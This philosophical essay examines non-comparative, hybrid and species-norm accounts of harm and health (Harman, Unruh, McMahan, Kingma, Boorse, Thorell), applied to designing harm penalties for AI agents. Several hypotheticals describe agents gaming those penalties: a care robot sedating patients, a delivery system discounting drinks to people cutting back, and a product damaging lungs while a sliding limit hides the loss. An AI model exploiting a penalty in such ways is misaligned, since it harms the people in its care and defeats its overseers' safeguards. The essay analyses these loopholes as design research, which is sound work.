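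### Bad states and what causes them

The shortfall version resembles non-comparative accounts of harm, which count certain bad states as harms in themselves. In *Harming as Causing Harm*, Harman (2009) says that one person harms another by causing them pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. To explain what makes a state bad, Harman offers the earlier answer that it is in some way worse than the normal healthy state for the species.

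The list mentions death separately, and a designer would have to do the same. Under the causal version, the penalty is 60 points for killing the person at 60 and 84 points for killing anyone at 84 or above. Few people would accept a smaller penalty for killing the sick. The plain counterfactual loss has the same fault if it measures only lung function.

Unlike the shortfall version, Harman's condition requires the agent to have *caused* the bad state, so no one counts as having harmed the untouched patient. But people who were already in a bad state pose a problem for it. Harman discusses a patient who is almost blind because a film of fatty tissue covers the retina. A surgeon can remove only part of the film, which leaves the patient with a milder impairment. The surgeon has caused that milder impairment, but calling this harm would be odd. Harman replies that the surgeon did not cause the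 patient to be visually impaired, since the patient was impaired already.

The same reply would excuse a man who hits a partially sighted person with a broken bottle and makes their sight worse. Harman therefore suggests that one also harms someone by causing them to be in a bad state *rather than* a better one. This condition covers the man with the bottle but not the surgeon. So Harman's account also has to compare states when someone is below the normal level. Beckers and colleagues use this kind of contrast, and a penalty needs it too, as the case of the person lowered from 60 to 55 shows.

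In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) argues that Harman's account still counts some harmless acts as harms. Someone has lost an arm, and a magician gives them a new one that hurts when they raise it and often falls asleep. The magician has caused the person to have a mediocre arm, which seems to be a bad state, so Harman appears committed to saying that the magician harmed them. Rabenberg finds that implausible. The causal version also counts no harm here, because without the magician the person would have had no arm. Similarly, an agent that raises someone's lung score from 40 to 60 receives no penalty under the causal version, but it still receives a penalty of 24 under the shortfall version.

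Harman accepts that ordinary surgery harms the patient. A surgeon who removes an appendix causes pain and a wound. The surgeon has a strong reason not to cause these harms, but the need to prevent something worse outweighs it. But Harman does not think an act is justified merely because it does someone more good than harm.

Here a normal level would be useful because it could mark where preventing harm ends and providing benefits begins. An agent following Harman's view could cause a small injury to raise someone's lung function from 60 to 84, but would need further justification, such as the person's agreement, to cause the same injury to raise it from 100 to 120. The plain counterfactual loss has no such dividing point. This seems to be the best argument for the normal-function baseline, but it depends on the moral claim that benefits above the normal level do less to justify injuries,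 and biology provides no evidence for or against that claim.

The causal version cannot reproduce Harman's answer to the non-identity problem, because it needs f*, and people who would not otherwise have existed have no such score. A designer could penalize the agent by the full shortfall, L − f, for each person who exists because of its actions. The waste policy would then count as harmful, but so would any plan that leads to more births, since some of the children will be ill. Harman accepts that ordinary procreation harms the child in this sense and holds that the good things in an ordinary life justify it. But an agent that only minimized the penalty would prefer plans that lead to fewer births.

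### Whether a harmed condition needs the normal

The bioethicist John Harris tried to define a bad state without referring to what is normal. According to Sparrow's *Harris, harmed states, and sexed bodies*, Harris calls a state a "harmed condition" if, among other things, people have a strong rational preference not to be in it. To identify one, Harris imagines an unconscious patient in an emergency department. The patient is in a harmed condition if the doctors could easily reverse the condition and would be negligent not to.

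Harris compares a person's condition with the possible alternatives to it, not with what is normal for the species, so someone can be normal and still disabled. If damage to the ozone layer left white people very prone to skin cancer and darker-skinned people immune, Harris would call the white people disabled, however typical their skin was. Once enhancements become available, people with today's normal capacities may be in a harmed condition because they lack those enhancements.

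Sparrow's 2011 objection begins with a girl and a boy, both fourteen, who come to an emergency department with headaches and nausea. The doctors discover that neither has a womb. In this example, safe womb transplants exist and donors are available. Sparrow thinks the doctors would be negligent if they didn't offer a transplant to the girl, but not if they didn't offer one to the boy. Both patients lack the same organ, but girls normally have it and boys do not.

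Harris could reply that the boy is in a harmed condition too, but then ordinary men would become disabled as soon as the operation was safe. Sparrow adds that men already die about three to seven years earlier than women, and that Harris counts as harms both a shortened life and losses as small as the top joint of a little finger. Unless we judge each sex by its own norm, one will very likely come out worse. Half the population would then be in a harmed condition from birth, and parents who could choose an embryo's sex would have a duty to avoid that sex. In *Fear of a Female Planet*, his later contribution to the exchange, Sparrow reports that Harris denied that parents have this duty.

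The argument is persuasive about people whom nobody can consult, such as future children, but weaker for patients who can say what they want. The girl may well hope to bear a child one day, while the boy probably does not, and a doctor can ask them. Sparrow points out that Harris can't use this explanation, because the harmed condition is meant to guide choices between embryos and so depends on what it is rational to prefer, not on what a particular person wants. The designer of a hospital robot can take a particular patient's wishes into account.

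The case also concerns a duty to offer treatment, which the causal version leaves out when its only baseline is inaction. The shortfall version gives the same verdicts as Sparrow if the reference class accounts for sex, but it would also reward an agent for giving the girl a womb without asking her.

### Losses above the line

Neither version penalizes the agent for lowering someone from 120 to 100. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) discusses a similar case, in which a professor with a very high IQ takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. The professor is still very intelligent but seems to have been harmed. Rabenberg thinks the same of a genius whose brain injury leaves them with average intelligence.

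Some philosophers accept the opposite verdict. Seana Shiffrin holds that a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars has lost a benefit but has not been harmed. That may be acceptable for billionaires, but a penalty with this feature would ignore any loss of function above the limit. If only lung function counted, a surgical robot could remove tissue from someone at 120, leave them at 90, and incur no penalty under either version. Transplanting the tissue into the person at 60 would reduce the robot's penalty by up to 24 points under the shortfall version.

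Unruh's solution is to combine two standards. Someone suffers harm if they are badly off, or if they have less well-being than they had before. In symbols, with W for a person's welfare, T for a fixed threshold and C for a comparative baseline, the general form is:

harm if W < T or W < C

Unruh sets T at a neutral level of welfare, where life goes neither well nor badly. If we instead set T at the lower limit of normal, all four people in the lung example are in a harmed state. The person lowered to 100 has lost well-being, the person lowered from 90 to 80 has lost well-being and is also badly off, and the other two are badly off.

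The untouched patient is on this list because Unruh separates *harm* from *harming*. A person can be in a harmed state without anyone having put them there, and the hybrid account leaves it to a further theory to determine who, if anyone, did. The account therefore can't serve as a penalty by itself. A designer would have to add a causal test, as the causal version does to the shortfall version.

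Comparing someone only with their own past can also miss a harm. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* describes a boy who is recovering from a long illness until his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He is no worse off than before he took the drug, so by that comparison it did not harm him. On Unruh's account he is in a harmed state because he is ill, but his mother's part in it is a matter for the theory of harming. Using f* avoids this problem. If his lung function is 60 and would have risen to 90 without the drug, the causal version gives a harm of 24.

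Suppose, then, that a designer keeps f* as the comparison and adds the part of each loss that lies above the limit, multiplied by a weight w:

penalty = loss below L + w × loss above L

Unruh warns against adding up harms that are relative to different baselines, but here both parts of the loss are measured from f*. The four people now cost the agent 20w, 4 + 6w, 0 and 5 points:

| | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
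|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 120 to 100 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| From 90 to 80 | 4 | 4.6 | 7 | 10 |
| At 60, untouched | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From 60 to 55 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If w is 0, this is the causal version. If w is 1, it is the plain counterfactual loss, which doesn't depend on the normal level. So a designer can't repair the causal version by counting losses above the line in full, because that would remove the baseline. The baseline makes a difference only if losses above the line count for less than losses below it. The value of w also determines whose loss is the worst, which is the sickest person's at 0.1 and the fittest person's at 0.5.

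No fact about lungs determines w. One reason to set it below 1 is a moral principle that Derek Parfit called the Priority View, that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. But this principle suggests a weight that rises gradually as people get worse off, not one that jumps at 84.

### The species as a standard of misfortune

In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan questions whether a species norm can tell us who is badly off. He asks why a contented dog is not unfortunate, when a human being with the same level of well-being would be. One popular answer, which McMahan calls the Species Norm Account, compares an individual's well-being with the levels that the typical mental capacities of its species make possible. It doesn't use the species' average well-being, because in some periods of history life was terrible for nearly everyone,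 and we want to be able to say that nearly everyone was unfortunate then.

In McMahan's main counterexample, scientists engineer a chimpanzee to have the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child. Some years later, brain damage reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee. Nothing is wrong with it by the norm for its species, yet it seems to be in an unfortunate state. The case has the same structure as lowering someone from 120 to 100, but the loss is so large that it is much harder to dismiss as a lost benefit.

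The norm can also change. If such chimpanzees bred until they outnumbered the ordinary ones, the ordinary ones would become unfortunate even though their own lives had not changed, which McMahan considers absurd. The shortfall version has the same problem. If enhancement raised the mean lung score to 130 and the standard deviation stayed at 10, the lower limit would rise to about 114, and the agent would start to incur a 14-point penalty for a person at 100 whose lungs had not changed. Under the causal version, it would incur no penalty for that person.

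In another of McMahan's cases, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and a very dull man both have strokes that leave them with the mental life of a contented dog. Russell seems more unfortunate, but the Species Norm Account treats them alike because they belong to the same species and end up at the same level. Even the causal version would count lowering someone from 120 to 55 and lowering someone from 84 to 55 as the same 29-point harm.

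McMahan then compares an individual's current capacities with the highest that individual has ever had. This standard gives the right answer about Russell and the chimpanzee. Applied to lungs, it would also detect the fall from 120 to 100, though it would count ordinary ageing as a misfortune. But it fails for an infant whose brain damage stops all further development, because the infant never had higher capacities to lose. McMahan therefore adds the capacities that an individual was born with the *potential* to develop.

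Suppose another infant was born with the same impairment and never had the potential. On this proposal, only the brain-damaged infant is unfortunate, although neither will ever develop further. McMahan defends the distinction by suggesting that, if doctors could help only one of them, it would seem more important to repair the damaged brain than to enlarge the other. McMahan prefers this account to its rivals but concedes that it faces serious objections, not all of which McMahan can answer. Grau replies in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* that McMahan's later work already allows some comparison in judging deprivation, so McMahan ought to accept the species as a legitimate comparison.

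These cases count heavily against using a species norm as the only measure of what someone has lost. They count less against a designer who uses the norm only to give extra weight to people who are already badly off. McMahan assesses how well an individual's life is going, not whether an act harmed that individual. McMahan notes that someone can be harmed without being left deprived, as when a multimillionaire loses a million dollars.

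### Losses the patient asked for

Suppose a surgical robot sterilizes an adult who has asked for the operation. If we score fertility on the same scale as lung function, the patient's score falls from 100 to 0, a plain loss of function of 100 points. The robot's penalty is 84 points under either version. Yet the patient may be better off by any ordinary standard, in which case the operation is not a harm under the counterfactual comparative account.

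The error comes from using functioning in place of utility, so adjusting the lower limit or the causal test would not fix it. The definition from Beckers and colleagues gives the right answer if it uses the patient's own utility. They also allow other choices. If a parent refuses a child ice cream, for example, one might use the parent's view of what is good for the child. Biological functioning is another substitute, and it fails when a person has no use for the function.

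Another problem with the shortfall version is that the patient remains below normal after the operation, so the robot could reduce its penalty by restoring the patient's fertility. It would have the same incentive with everyone else it met who had chosen to be sterilized.

Disability raises the same difficulty and is more contested. In *Is Disability a Neutral Condition?*, Brown uses "disability" for conditions that involve reduced species-typical functioning and reports that many disabled people do not experience their lives as worse. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that a disability can make some parts of a life harder and others richer, and is neither good nor bad in itself. Brown rejects this view and holds that many disabilities are harmful in some respect, but that judging this requires comparing how the person would otherwise have fared, which depends on the circumstances.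 On either view, a penalty that treats every shortfall from normal functioning as a loss of well-being will sometimes be wrong.

One fix is to waive the penalty for any loss the person requested. Shiffrin's theory would build this into the definition of harm, because it counts a state as harmful when it clashes severely with the person's will. Sterilization would then be a harm if forced but not if requested. But Rabenberg gives good reasons not to let the will replace functioning altogether. Mice can be harmed, though they probably have no will in the relevant sense. A man too depressed to want anything is harmed if someone breaks his arm. And when a parent orders a child to stop playing in the mud, this may go entirely against the child's will without harming her.

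So a designer would probably keep functioning as the standard and treat requests as exceptions. Harman's view suggests that a request should not always be enough, because many justifications for causing harm require consent, but consent alone does not justify it. The wish not to have children seems a sufficient reason for sterilization. It is less clear what reason would be sufficient for removing a healthy lung from someone who asked. Measuring how well the patient's organs work would not settle this, so the robot or its supervisors would have to judge the patient's reasons, and also whether the patient understood the operation and was free from pressure.

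## Typical responses to damage, and damage that becomes typical

The lung example gave each of the four people a single score, but organs adjust to circumstances. A heart beats slowly during sleep and quickly on the stairs, and neither rate is a defect. So anyone who defines health as typical functioning has to specify which circumstances they mean. In 2010 the philosopher Elselijn Kingma argued that Boorse cannot do this without classifying some badly poisoned people as healthy.

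### A poisoned liver that behaves typically

One of Kingma's examples is an overdose of paracetamol, a common painkiller. The overdose nearly stops the liver from working, but almost anyone's liver would respond in the same way, so the response is typical of the situation. Her argument has four steps:

1. On Boorse's theory, an organ is healthy if it does what is typical of its reference class, at least as efficiently as is typical.
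2. What healthy organs do varies with the situation, so we should compare an organ with others in the same situation.
3. In some situations, such as an overdose, organs typically fail.
4. An organ that fails in one of these situations is therefore healthy, which is plainly false.

One could reject step 2 and ignore the situation. Kingma shows what that would cost with four cases about a woman called Carol, which Thorell (2021), in *Pathology as Reduced Efficiency*, retells:

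| Carol's situation | Her digestive system | Typical in that situation? | Healthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting after a meal | works at full capacity | yes | yes |
| Fasting | almost idle | yes | yes |
| Exercising | almost idle | yes | yes |
| Resting after a meal, with a paralysing poison in her gut | almost idle | yes | no |

We can't single out the poisoning either by taking the situation into account or by ignoring it. All four cases count as healthy if we consider the situation, and the last three count as unhealthy if we don't, because an idle digestive system falls far short of one at full capacity.

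A harm baseline that accounted for the situation in this way would be nearly useless, because most injuries are typical responses to their causes. If a warehouse robot drops a heavy crate on someone's foot, the bones break, as most people's would.

Boorse's definition mentions only typical occasions, so it excludes overdoses and falling crates only if they are rare. But harms can be common, and *Health and environment from adaptation to adaptivity* gives the example of malaria. Human bodies evolved in places with malaria, so the parasites that cause it are part of the normal environment, yet an infected person is not healthy. Similarly, if a robot drops crates every day, the accident becomes typical.

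### Losing an ability

Daniel Hausman replied in 2011 that Kingma had confused whether it is normal for a liver to lose its abilities after an overdose with whether it is normal to have a liver without those abilities. The loss may be normal, but the resulting liver is not, because few people have taken an overdose and such livers are rare in the reference class as a whole. Health depends on which abilities an organ has, not on how it lost them. When Carol fasts or exercises, her digestive system is idle but could still digest a meal, and after the poison it could not. Boorse had already suggested something similar by requiring that organs be *ready* to perform their functions.

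Garson and Piccinini (2014), in *Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations*, build a similar idea into the definition of a function. An organ's functions are its non-negligible contributions to survival or to inclusive fitness, a measure of reproductive success that also counts help given to relatives. The appropriate situations for a function are the typical ones in which the organ makes that contribution, and an appropriate rate is one that makes the contribution adequate. An organ is dysfunctional if it cannot perform its function at an appropriate rate in those situations.

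The appropriate situations for digestion presumably include resting with food in the gut, when Carol's poisoned system cannot work at an adequate rate. They do not include fasting, and exercise does not take away the ability to digest a meal later. The definition also seems to handle malaria, because if an infected person's blood carries too little oxygen, it does not contribute adequately to survival, however common the infection is.

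Much then depends on what counts as adequate. An early version of the theory appeared in a blog post, *Functions and their Appropriate Rate of Performance* (2011). A reader commented that the word "appropriate" carries "a kind of normative weight", but thought this was unavoidable in biology. Garson and Piccinini define "appropriate" by contributions to survival and fitness, so the word need not bring in values. But a person with strong lungs can probably lose some lung capacity without dying any sooner, and somebody has to decide how much can be lost before the contribution is no longer adequate.

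In 2016, Kingma responded to Hausman by pointing to healthy conditions that change what a body can do. A pregnant woman is less able to run, lift things or hold urine, and her immune system is partly suppressed. Compared with her whole reference class, she lacks normal abilities, so Hausman's reply seems to imply that pregnancy is a collection of diseases. Sleep raises the same problem. We could compare pregnant women only with one another, but then it is hard to see why we should not do the same for people who have taken an overdose.

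Thorell defends Hausman with a more exact account of abilities. Each organ has a *disposition profile*, a table of how it would perform a given function in every possible situation. For a heart, the entries might give the rate and force of its beat. Carol's digestion after a meal and her digestion during a fast are two entries in the same table. To measure an organ's efficiency, Thorell takes a standard member of the reference class, swaps in the patient's profile for that organ, and compares how much longer each version could expect to live:

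efficiency = life expectancy with the patient's profile ÷ life expectancy with the standard profile

Thorell's example is Curt, a 60-year-old with an acute leukaemia that would kill him in about 0.2 years without treatment. If the standard man of 60 can expect 20 more years, the efficiency of Curt's bone marrow is 0.2 ÷ 20, or 0.01. An organ is pathological if its efficiency is at or below a cut-off, which Thorell leaves to convention but places nearer to 1 than to 0. The calculation excludes the effects of medical treatment, so a machine that gave someone a disease and then controlled it with drugs would still have lowered the affected organ's efficiency.

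On this account, a situation includes facts inside the body, such as the presence of a fetus and the levels of certain hormones. Any woman in the class would have trouble running in that situation, so a pregnant woman's table is the same as everyone else's, and pregnancy is not a counterexample.

This works for pregnancy but seems to bring back the problem of the poison. The poison in Carol's gut is also inside her body, and one of Thorell's own examples of an unlikely situation is having a certain poison in one's stomach, which would stop anyone's digestion. If the poison has destroyed tissue, Carol could not digest a meal even after it had gone, so her table has changed and Thorell gets the right answer. If it only paralyses her gut until it wears off, her table is the same as before, and it seems to follow that nothing is wrong with her digestive system in the meantime. Thorell could treat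 the poison as part of the organ's condition instead of its situation, but would then need a reason not to treat the fetus and the hormones in the same way. The fact that pregnancy is common and poisoning rare is not a good enough reason, because malaria is also common in some places.

A care robot could exploit this gap by sedating patients so that they need less attention. Their organs would work normally once the drug wore off, so a penalty on lost abilities would miss the sedation. Measuring what patients can do at that moment would detect it, but would also count sleep as a harm. Hausman's reply does work for lasting damage, and it is easy to apply to lungs. In a standard lung test, patients breathe out as hard as they can, so the score measures an ability rather than what their lungs were doing beforehand.

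### The same choice in the inaction baselines

Judging an organ by what is typical in its present situation resembles using the stepwise inaction baseline, which takes as given the world as it was just before the agent's last action. Both standards treat damage already under way as part of the baseline. In the red-light case, a collision is the default once the car is moving, and liver failure is typical once someone has taken an overdose.

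Ignoring the situation is more like using the initial inaction baseline, which keeps comparing the rescued vase with the broken one in a world where the agent did nothing. The whole vase and the idle, fasting gut both count as deviations, even though each is as it should be.

The likeness is only partial. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline penalizes an agent for giving someone an overdose, because the forecasts with and without the drug differ, but it gives the agent no reason to supply the antidote afterwards. A standard of what is typical after an overdose would not count the poisoning as harm at any point. The initial inaction baseline also differs from a standard that ignores the situation, because it wouldn't treat fasting as a defect. If Carol would have fasted anyway, her gut is idle in the comparison world too. In this respect, a standard that ignores the situation is closer to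 the starting-state baseline, under which the agent took the diner's sushi.

The biggest difference is that Hausman's solution has no equivalent for the stepwise baseline. His solution works because most people in the reference class have not taken an overdose, so they provide a standard that the poisoning did not affect. But the stepwise comparison world contains all the damage the agent did before its latest action. Measuring abilities in that world doesn't help, because relative reachability already measures what the agent could still bring about, and under the stepwise baseline it gives the agent no reason to close the front door.

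### Damage that everyone shares

A population can provide an unaffected standard only while most of its members are undamaged. Thorell repeats two of Peter Schwartz's examples of common diseases. An estimated 30 per cent of dogs in some breeds have a disorder of the hip joint, and more than 17 per cent of men over 70 have urinary trouble caused by an enlarged prostate. If the limit of normal is the fifth percentile of the class, no more than 5 per cent of the class can be below it, however common a disease is.

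In 1977, Boorse addressed the problem that medicine counts tooth decay, thickened arteries and lung irritation from polluted air as diseases even where everybody has them. Part of his answer is that a body part has to work at each of its usual locations. Nearly everyone has some tooth decay, but any particular spot on a tooth is sound in most people, so a decayed spot is atypical. This may also explain how Boorse could keep a statistical definition in 2024 while accepting that coronary atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the heart's arteries, is nearly universal.

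The answer fails when damage is the same everywhere, as Boorse concedes for lung irritation. By this rule, a product that scarred everyone's lungs at random spots would cause disease, but one that thinned all their lung tissue evenly would not, even if it left people much shorter of breath.

To handle such cases, Boorse added his clause on limitations caused by the environment, because he thinks the species design should describe the organism itself, without the effects of its surroundings. The clause doesn't apply to internal defects. Boorse accepts that, on this view, no genetic disease can be universal, and that the internal decline of normal ageing is not a disease, although some medical authors list it as one.

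Under this clause, the product that thins everyone's lungs does cause disease. But the limitation has to be relative to how well people would breathe without the product, since everyone has the same thin lungs. For these cases, Boorse has replaced the statistical comparison with a counterfactual one. He also grants that the distinction between external and internal causes is one of degree. Mountain air also limits what lungs can do, and it is unclear why living at altitude should not count as an injury.

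Another way to deal with universal damage is to collect the statistics over a longer period. Boorse's 1977 paper hints at this when it describes diseases as failures to reach the point where the rest of the species "has been for millennia". But in that passage Boorse is explaining why lagging behind the most advanced members of a species isn't a disease, and his formal definitions set no period. Garson argues in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* that Boorse's account depends on history anyway, because history is implicit in the idea of what is statistically typical.

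Averaging over a thousand years would make a few bad years almost irrelevant. But it would also include many generations who lived with hunger and parasites, so the average might be lower than today's, and nobody has their lung scores. In 2013, Kraemer proposed a statistical theory of functions meant to handle epidemic and universal disease, with a normal range of two standard deviations either side of the mean. This range moves with the mean of the reference class, so what counts as normal depends heavily on which people, from which years, belong to the class.

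Thorell's standard is the set of profiles that gives the longest life expectancy among those *readily attainable* for a significant share of the class in common environments, rather than a statistical average. A profile is readily attainable if a person could have had it, even if they no longer can. A long-term smoker's lungs will not recover, but unscarred lungs are readily attainable in this sense because not smoking was a realistic possibility. The same applies, at least at first, to people who use a harmful product. But Thorell suggests thinking of common environments as sets of likely situations, and if the product stays in every home for thirty years, situations without it stop being likely. Thorell says that how remote a possibility can be and still count is partly a matter of convention.

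### Five years of a harmful product

Suppose an AI agent designs a household product that lowers everyone's lung function by 5 per cent a year. The scores start out as in the earlier lung example, and each year every person keeps 95 per cent of the previous year's score. A health agency re-estimates the lower limit, L, every year as the fifth percentile of the current population. The table compares this sliding limit with one that the agency froze at the start. (The limit starts at 83.6, which the table rounds to 84.)

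| Years of use | Mean score | Sliding limit | Share below the sliding limit | Share below the frozen limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 84 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 95 | 79 | 5% | 11% |
| 2 | 90 | 75 | 5% | 23% |
| 3 | 86 | 72 | 5% | 40% |
| 4 | 81 | 68 | 5% | 60% |
| 5 | 77 | 65 | 5% | 79% |

After five years, the average person has lost 23 points. Under the causal version of the normal-function baseline, the sliding limit registers no harm to this person, whose score of 77 is above the limit of 65, or to anyone else who started above the limit. Only the 5 per cent who were below it from the beginning add to the penalty, which is about 160 points per 1,000 people, out of a real loss of about 22,600.

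The shortfall version is worse because it slightly rewards the agent for the damage. The gap between each low score and the limit shrinks by 23 per cent along with everything else, so the penalty falls from a little over 200 points per 1,000 people to about 160.

This can happen even if the damage isn't universal. If only half the population used the product, the sliding limit would still fall to about 67 after five years, because a percentile limit depends on the people at the bottom of the distribution, and by then nearly all of them would be users. Hausman's comparisons of efficiency, which do not depend on statistics, would still rank the damaged lungs below the old ones, but they would not provide a limit.

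With the frozen limit, the causal version gives a penalty of about 6,900 points per 1,000 people. This is much closer to the real loss than 160, but still less than a third of it, because losses above the limit don't count. The average person isn't counted as harmed until the fourth year. Pooling scores over several years gives results in between. After five years of damage, the mean of the last ten years' scores would have fallen by 7 points, and the mean of the last thousand years' by less than 0.1.

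The frozen limit is a starting-state baseline for a whole population, and it has the same fault of ignoring every later change, good or bad. Suppose cleaner air and less smoking raise the mean to 110. An agent could then lower the average person's score by 26 points without taking it below a limit frozen at 84. A re-estimated limit would be about 94, so the last 10 of those points would count. A limit frozen when nearly everyone breathed coal smoke would presumably be even lower than 84.

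People may also welcome changes that reduce a function. Average muscle strength may fall because machines do the heavy lifting, and average fertility falls if most adults choose long-acting contraceptives. Under a frozen limit, a machine that helped bring about either change would count as causing harm on a huge scale, and we couldn't tell these cases from the damaged lungs by the scores alone. But freezing the limit does remove the problem in the enhancement example, where an unchanged person fell below the limit because other people improved.

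A designer could freeze the limit and let a committee revise it when the population changed for a good reason. The committee would have to judge which reasons were good, so the baseline would depend on its values, but it would make that judgment openly, and people could argue with the decision.

The limit could also come from the comparison world, as an estimate of what the fifth percentile would have been if the agent had never released its product. This limit would rise if the air got cleaner, but the agent's own damage would not lower it. Setting it would require estimating the health of a whole population without the product, which is much easier while some people still don't use it.

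This approach can understate the damage when several agents cause it at once. Suppose two companies' agents each release a product that lowers lung function by 5 per cent a year. After five years the mean is about 60. If either agent had done nothing, the other's product would still have lowered the mean to 77 and the limit to 65. Under the causal version, each agent's penalty for the average person is therefore about 5 points, although that person has lost 40. With the limit frozen at 84, each penalty would be about 17.5.

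## The comparison group and the lower limit of normal

After choosing which year's population to use, we still have to decide which people from that year belong in the comparison and how far below them a person can fall before the shortfall counts. In the lung example, the comparison group was the healthy members of the reference class and the cut-off was the fifth percentile, but neither choice was justified. Boorse compares a person with others of the same age and sex and leaves the cut-off to convention. Critics have attacked both choices.

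### Heavy drinkers with normal livers

Separate comparison groups allow for healthy differences between bodies, but they can also cause a disease to be counted as healthy. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, gives the example of uncommonly heavy drinkers. If they formed a reference class of their own, a damaged liver would be typical of the class and therefore healthy. The dispute here is about which people to compare, whereas the dispute about the poisoned liver was about which situation to compare.

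An agent could benefit from such a class. Suppose an AI system runs a drinks-delivery service and learns to send discounts to people who are trying to drink less. If its penalty for harm is based on comparing each customer's liver with the livers of other heavy drinkers, the penalty will be small or zero.

Kingma argues that Boorse can't reject heavy drinkers as a reference class because their livers are diseased, since reference classes are supposed to help determine what is diseased. Boorse needs some other fact that justifies using women and forty-year-olds as reference classes but not heavy drinkers. His definition requires a reference class to be natural, to be uniform and to share a functional design, so Kingma looks for that fact in each requirement.

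If a "natural" comparison group means one that occurs in nature, groups of sick people qualify. If it means a common one, short-sighted people qualify, but queen bees don't, although they clearly need a standard of their own. If it means a natural kind, it is hard to see why men would qualify and people with Down's syndrome would not, since both groups have recognizable features that come from a genetic difference. If both are natural kinds, we need a further reason to accept only men as a comparison group.

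Uniformity doesn't distinguish normal from abnormal either, because people with the same disease also have features in common. An atlas of pathology shows these features, just as an anatomical atlas shows what women have in common, and they make many genetic syndromes easy to recognize.

"Design" might refer to whatever is innate or genetic. But Huntington's disease is genetic, while people acquire their age and some animals acquire their sex. "Design" might instead refer to the variations that natural selection has maintained. Boorse can't use this definition because he rejects the idea that evolution is relevant to health. Defenders of the selected-effect account could use it, but they would have to explain why some traits that selection maintains, such as sickle-cell anaemia, are nevertheless diseases.

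Kingma then imagines a rival theory that is identical to Boorse's except that it also divides people by sexual orientation. On Boorse's theory, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with the reproductive function typical of men in general. Boorse accepts this result but denies that it makes homosexuality bad or in need of treatment. On the rival theory, gay men are healthy because they are compared with other gay men. Kingma argues that no empirical fact favours one theory over the other, so we cannot use Boorse's theory to decide whether homosexuality is a disease, because its choice of groups already presupposes an answer. Boorse's list of groups also seems to have changed. Kingma reads his 1977 paper as dividing people by race too, but his 1997 definition mentions only species, sex and age.

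In 2012 Jakub Wiśniewski proposed a factual test: a group qualifies as a comparison group if the features its members share do not lower their chances of survival and reproduction below the average for the species. Heavy drinkers would presumably fail. Kingma replied in *A note on being healthy* (2012) that men would fail too, because they die earlier than women in nearly all societies. If the test ignored small reductions so that men passed, people with a cold would also pass.

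Grouping people by age is also a problem, because newborns die at a higher rate than average. Wiśniewski answers that age itself does not cause the deaths. But if a trait is ruled out only if it causes deaths, people with a disease can still be made a comparison group by using a harmless sign of the disease. For example, "people with glucose in their urine" would qualify, because the glucose doesn't shorten lives, although the diabetes that causes it does.

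### Two replies from 2020

Hershenov's *A naturalist response to Kingma's critique of naturalist accounts of disease* (2020) argues that naturalists can defend their choice of comparison groups, and of survival and reproduction as goals, without circular reasoning or value-driven judgements. Werkhoven's *Health and Reference Classes* (2020) defends the choice of groups in more than one way.

Werkhoven responds to the charge of circularity by separating what a definition means from the reasons for accepting it. A reader can understand "statistically typical functioning among women of forty" without knowing what health is. We use prior beliefs about who is healthy only to test the definition, much as a philosopher might test a theory of causation against clear cases of cause and effect. This seems to answer the charge, but it does less to keep values out. If doctors' beliefs about who is healthy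 reflected their values, a theory fitted to those beliefs would too.

Werkhoven replies, as Boorse does, that the clear cases do not depend on people's values. Lung cancer would be a disease in a caveman even if nobody had ever minded it. And if values did guide how conditions were first sorted, those classed as diseases might still share a factual property that could define disease without mentioning values.

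Werkhoven's most useful argument is that a condition can't define its own comparison group when its health status is in question. To find out whether short-sightedness is pathological, for example, we have to compare short-sighted people with people who see clearly, because we would learn nothing from comparing them only with one another. This rule excludes Kingma's rival theory and presumably the class of heavy drinkers. Werkhoven argues that species and sex can still define comparison groups because it makes no sense to ask whether being a parrot or being female is healthy.

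This last step is less secure. As Sparrow pointed out against Harris, men die several years earlier than women, so we can sensibly ask whether being male is bad for one's health. Werkhoven also concedes that we can meaningfully ask whether it is healthy to be a certain age. Werkhoven thinks we normally ask whether someone is healthy *for* their age, but doctors often ask the first question about bones.

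A designer could adapt Werkhoven's argument into a rule that the comparison group must not depend on anything the agent can influence. The drinks-delivery system influences how much its customers drink, so the designer could define their comparison group by age and sex but not by drinking. To apply the rule, the designer must know what the agent can affect but doesn't need a view about what is healthy. However, the rule doesn't pick out a single group. If a patient drank heavily long before a care robot arrived, the designer could still compare the patient with other heavy drinkers, and the robot could then damage the patient's liver further with little penalty.

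### One scan and two age groups

In reply to Kingma, Boorse says he is describing the concept of health that medicine already has, and that rival concepts "exist only in the minds of philosophers". Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, tests this reply against how doctors diagnose weak bones.

Bones lose mineral as people age, and doctors measure the loss with an X-ray scan. In 1994, a World Health Organization report defined osteoporosis by comparing the result with that of young adult women, even when the patient is old. The comparison gives a T-score:

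T = (patient's bone density − young adult mean) ÷ young adult standard deviation

A bone density T-score of −2.5 or lower means osteoporosis. If bone density in young women follows a bell curve, fewer than 1 in 100 young women score this low, but about 30 per cent of women past the menopause do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that young women have a mean bone density of 100 and 80-year-old women a mean of 74, both with a standard deviation of 12. A care robot keeps giving an 80-year-old woman steroid tablets she no longer needs, and her bone density falls from 73 to 64. The table shows the harm under the causal version of the normal-function baseline, with the lower limit at 2.5 standard deviations below each group's mean.

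| Comparison group | Score before | Score after | Lower limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | −2.25 | −3.0 | 70 | 6 |
| Women of eighty | −0.1 | −0.8 | 44 | 0 |

The robot has given her osteoporosis by the standard of young women, but her bone density was normal for her age before and still is, so the robot receives no penalty when she is compared with her own age group. She has lost the same amount of bone density in both rows. The risk of a fracture roughly doubles with each standard deviation of density lost, so hers has risen by about two-thirds. This matters a great deal at eighty, because 28.7 per cent of people who break a hip die within a year, according to British figures that Binney quotes.

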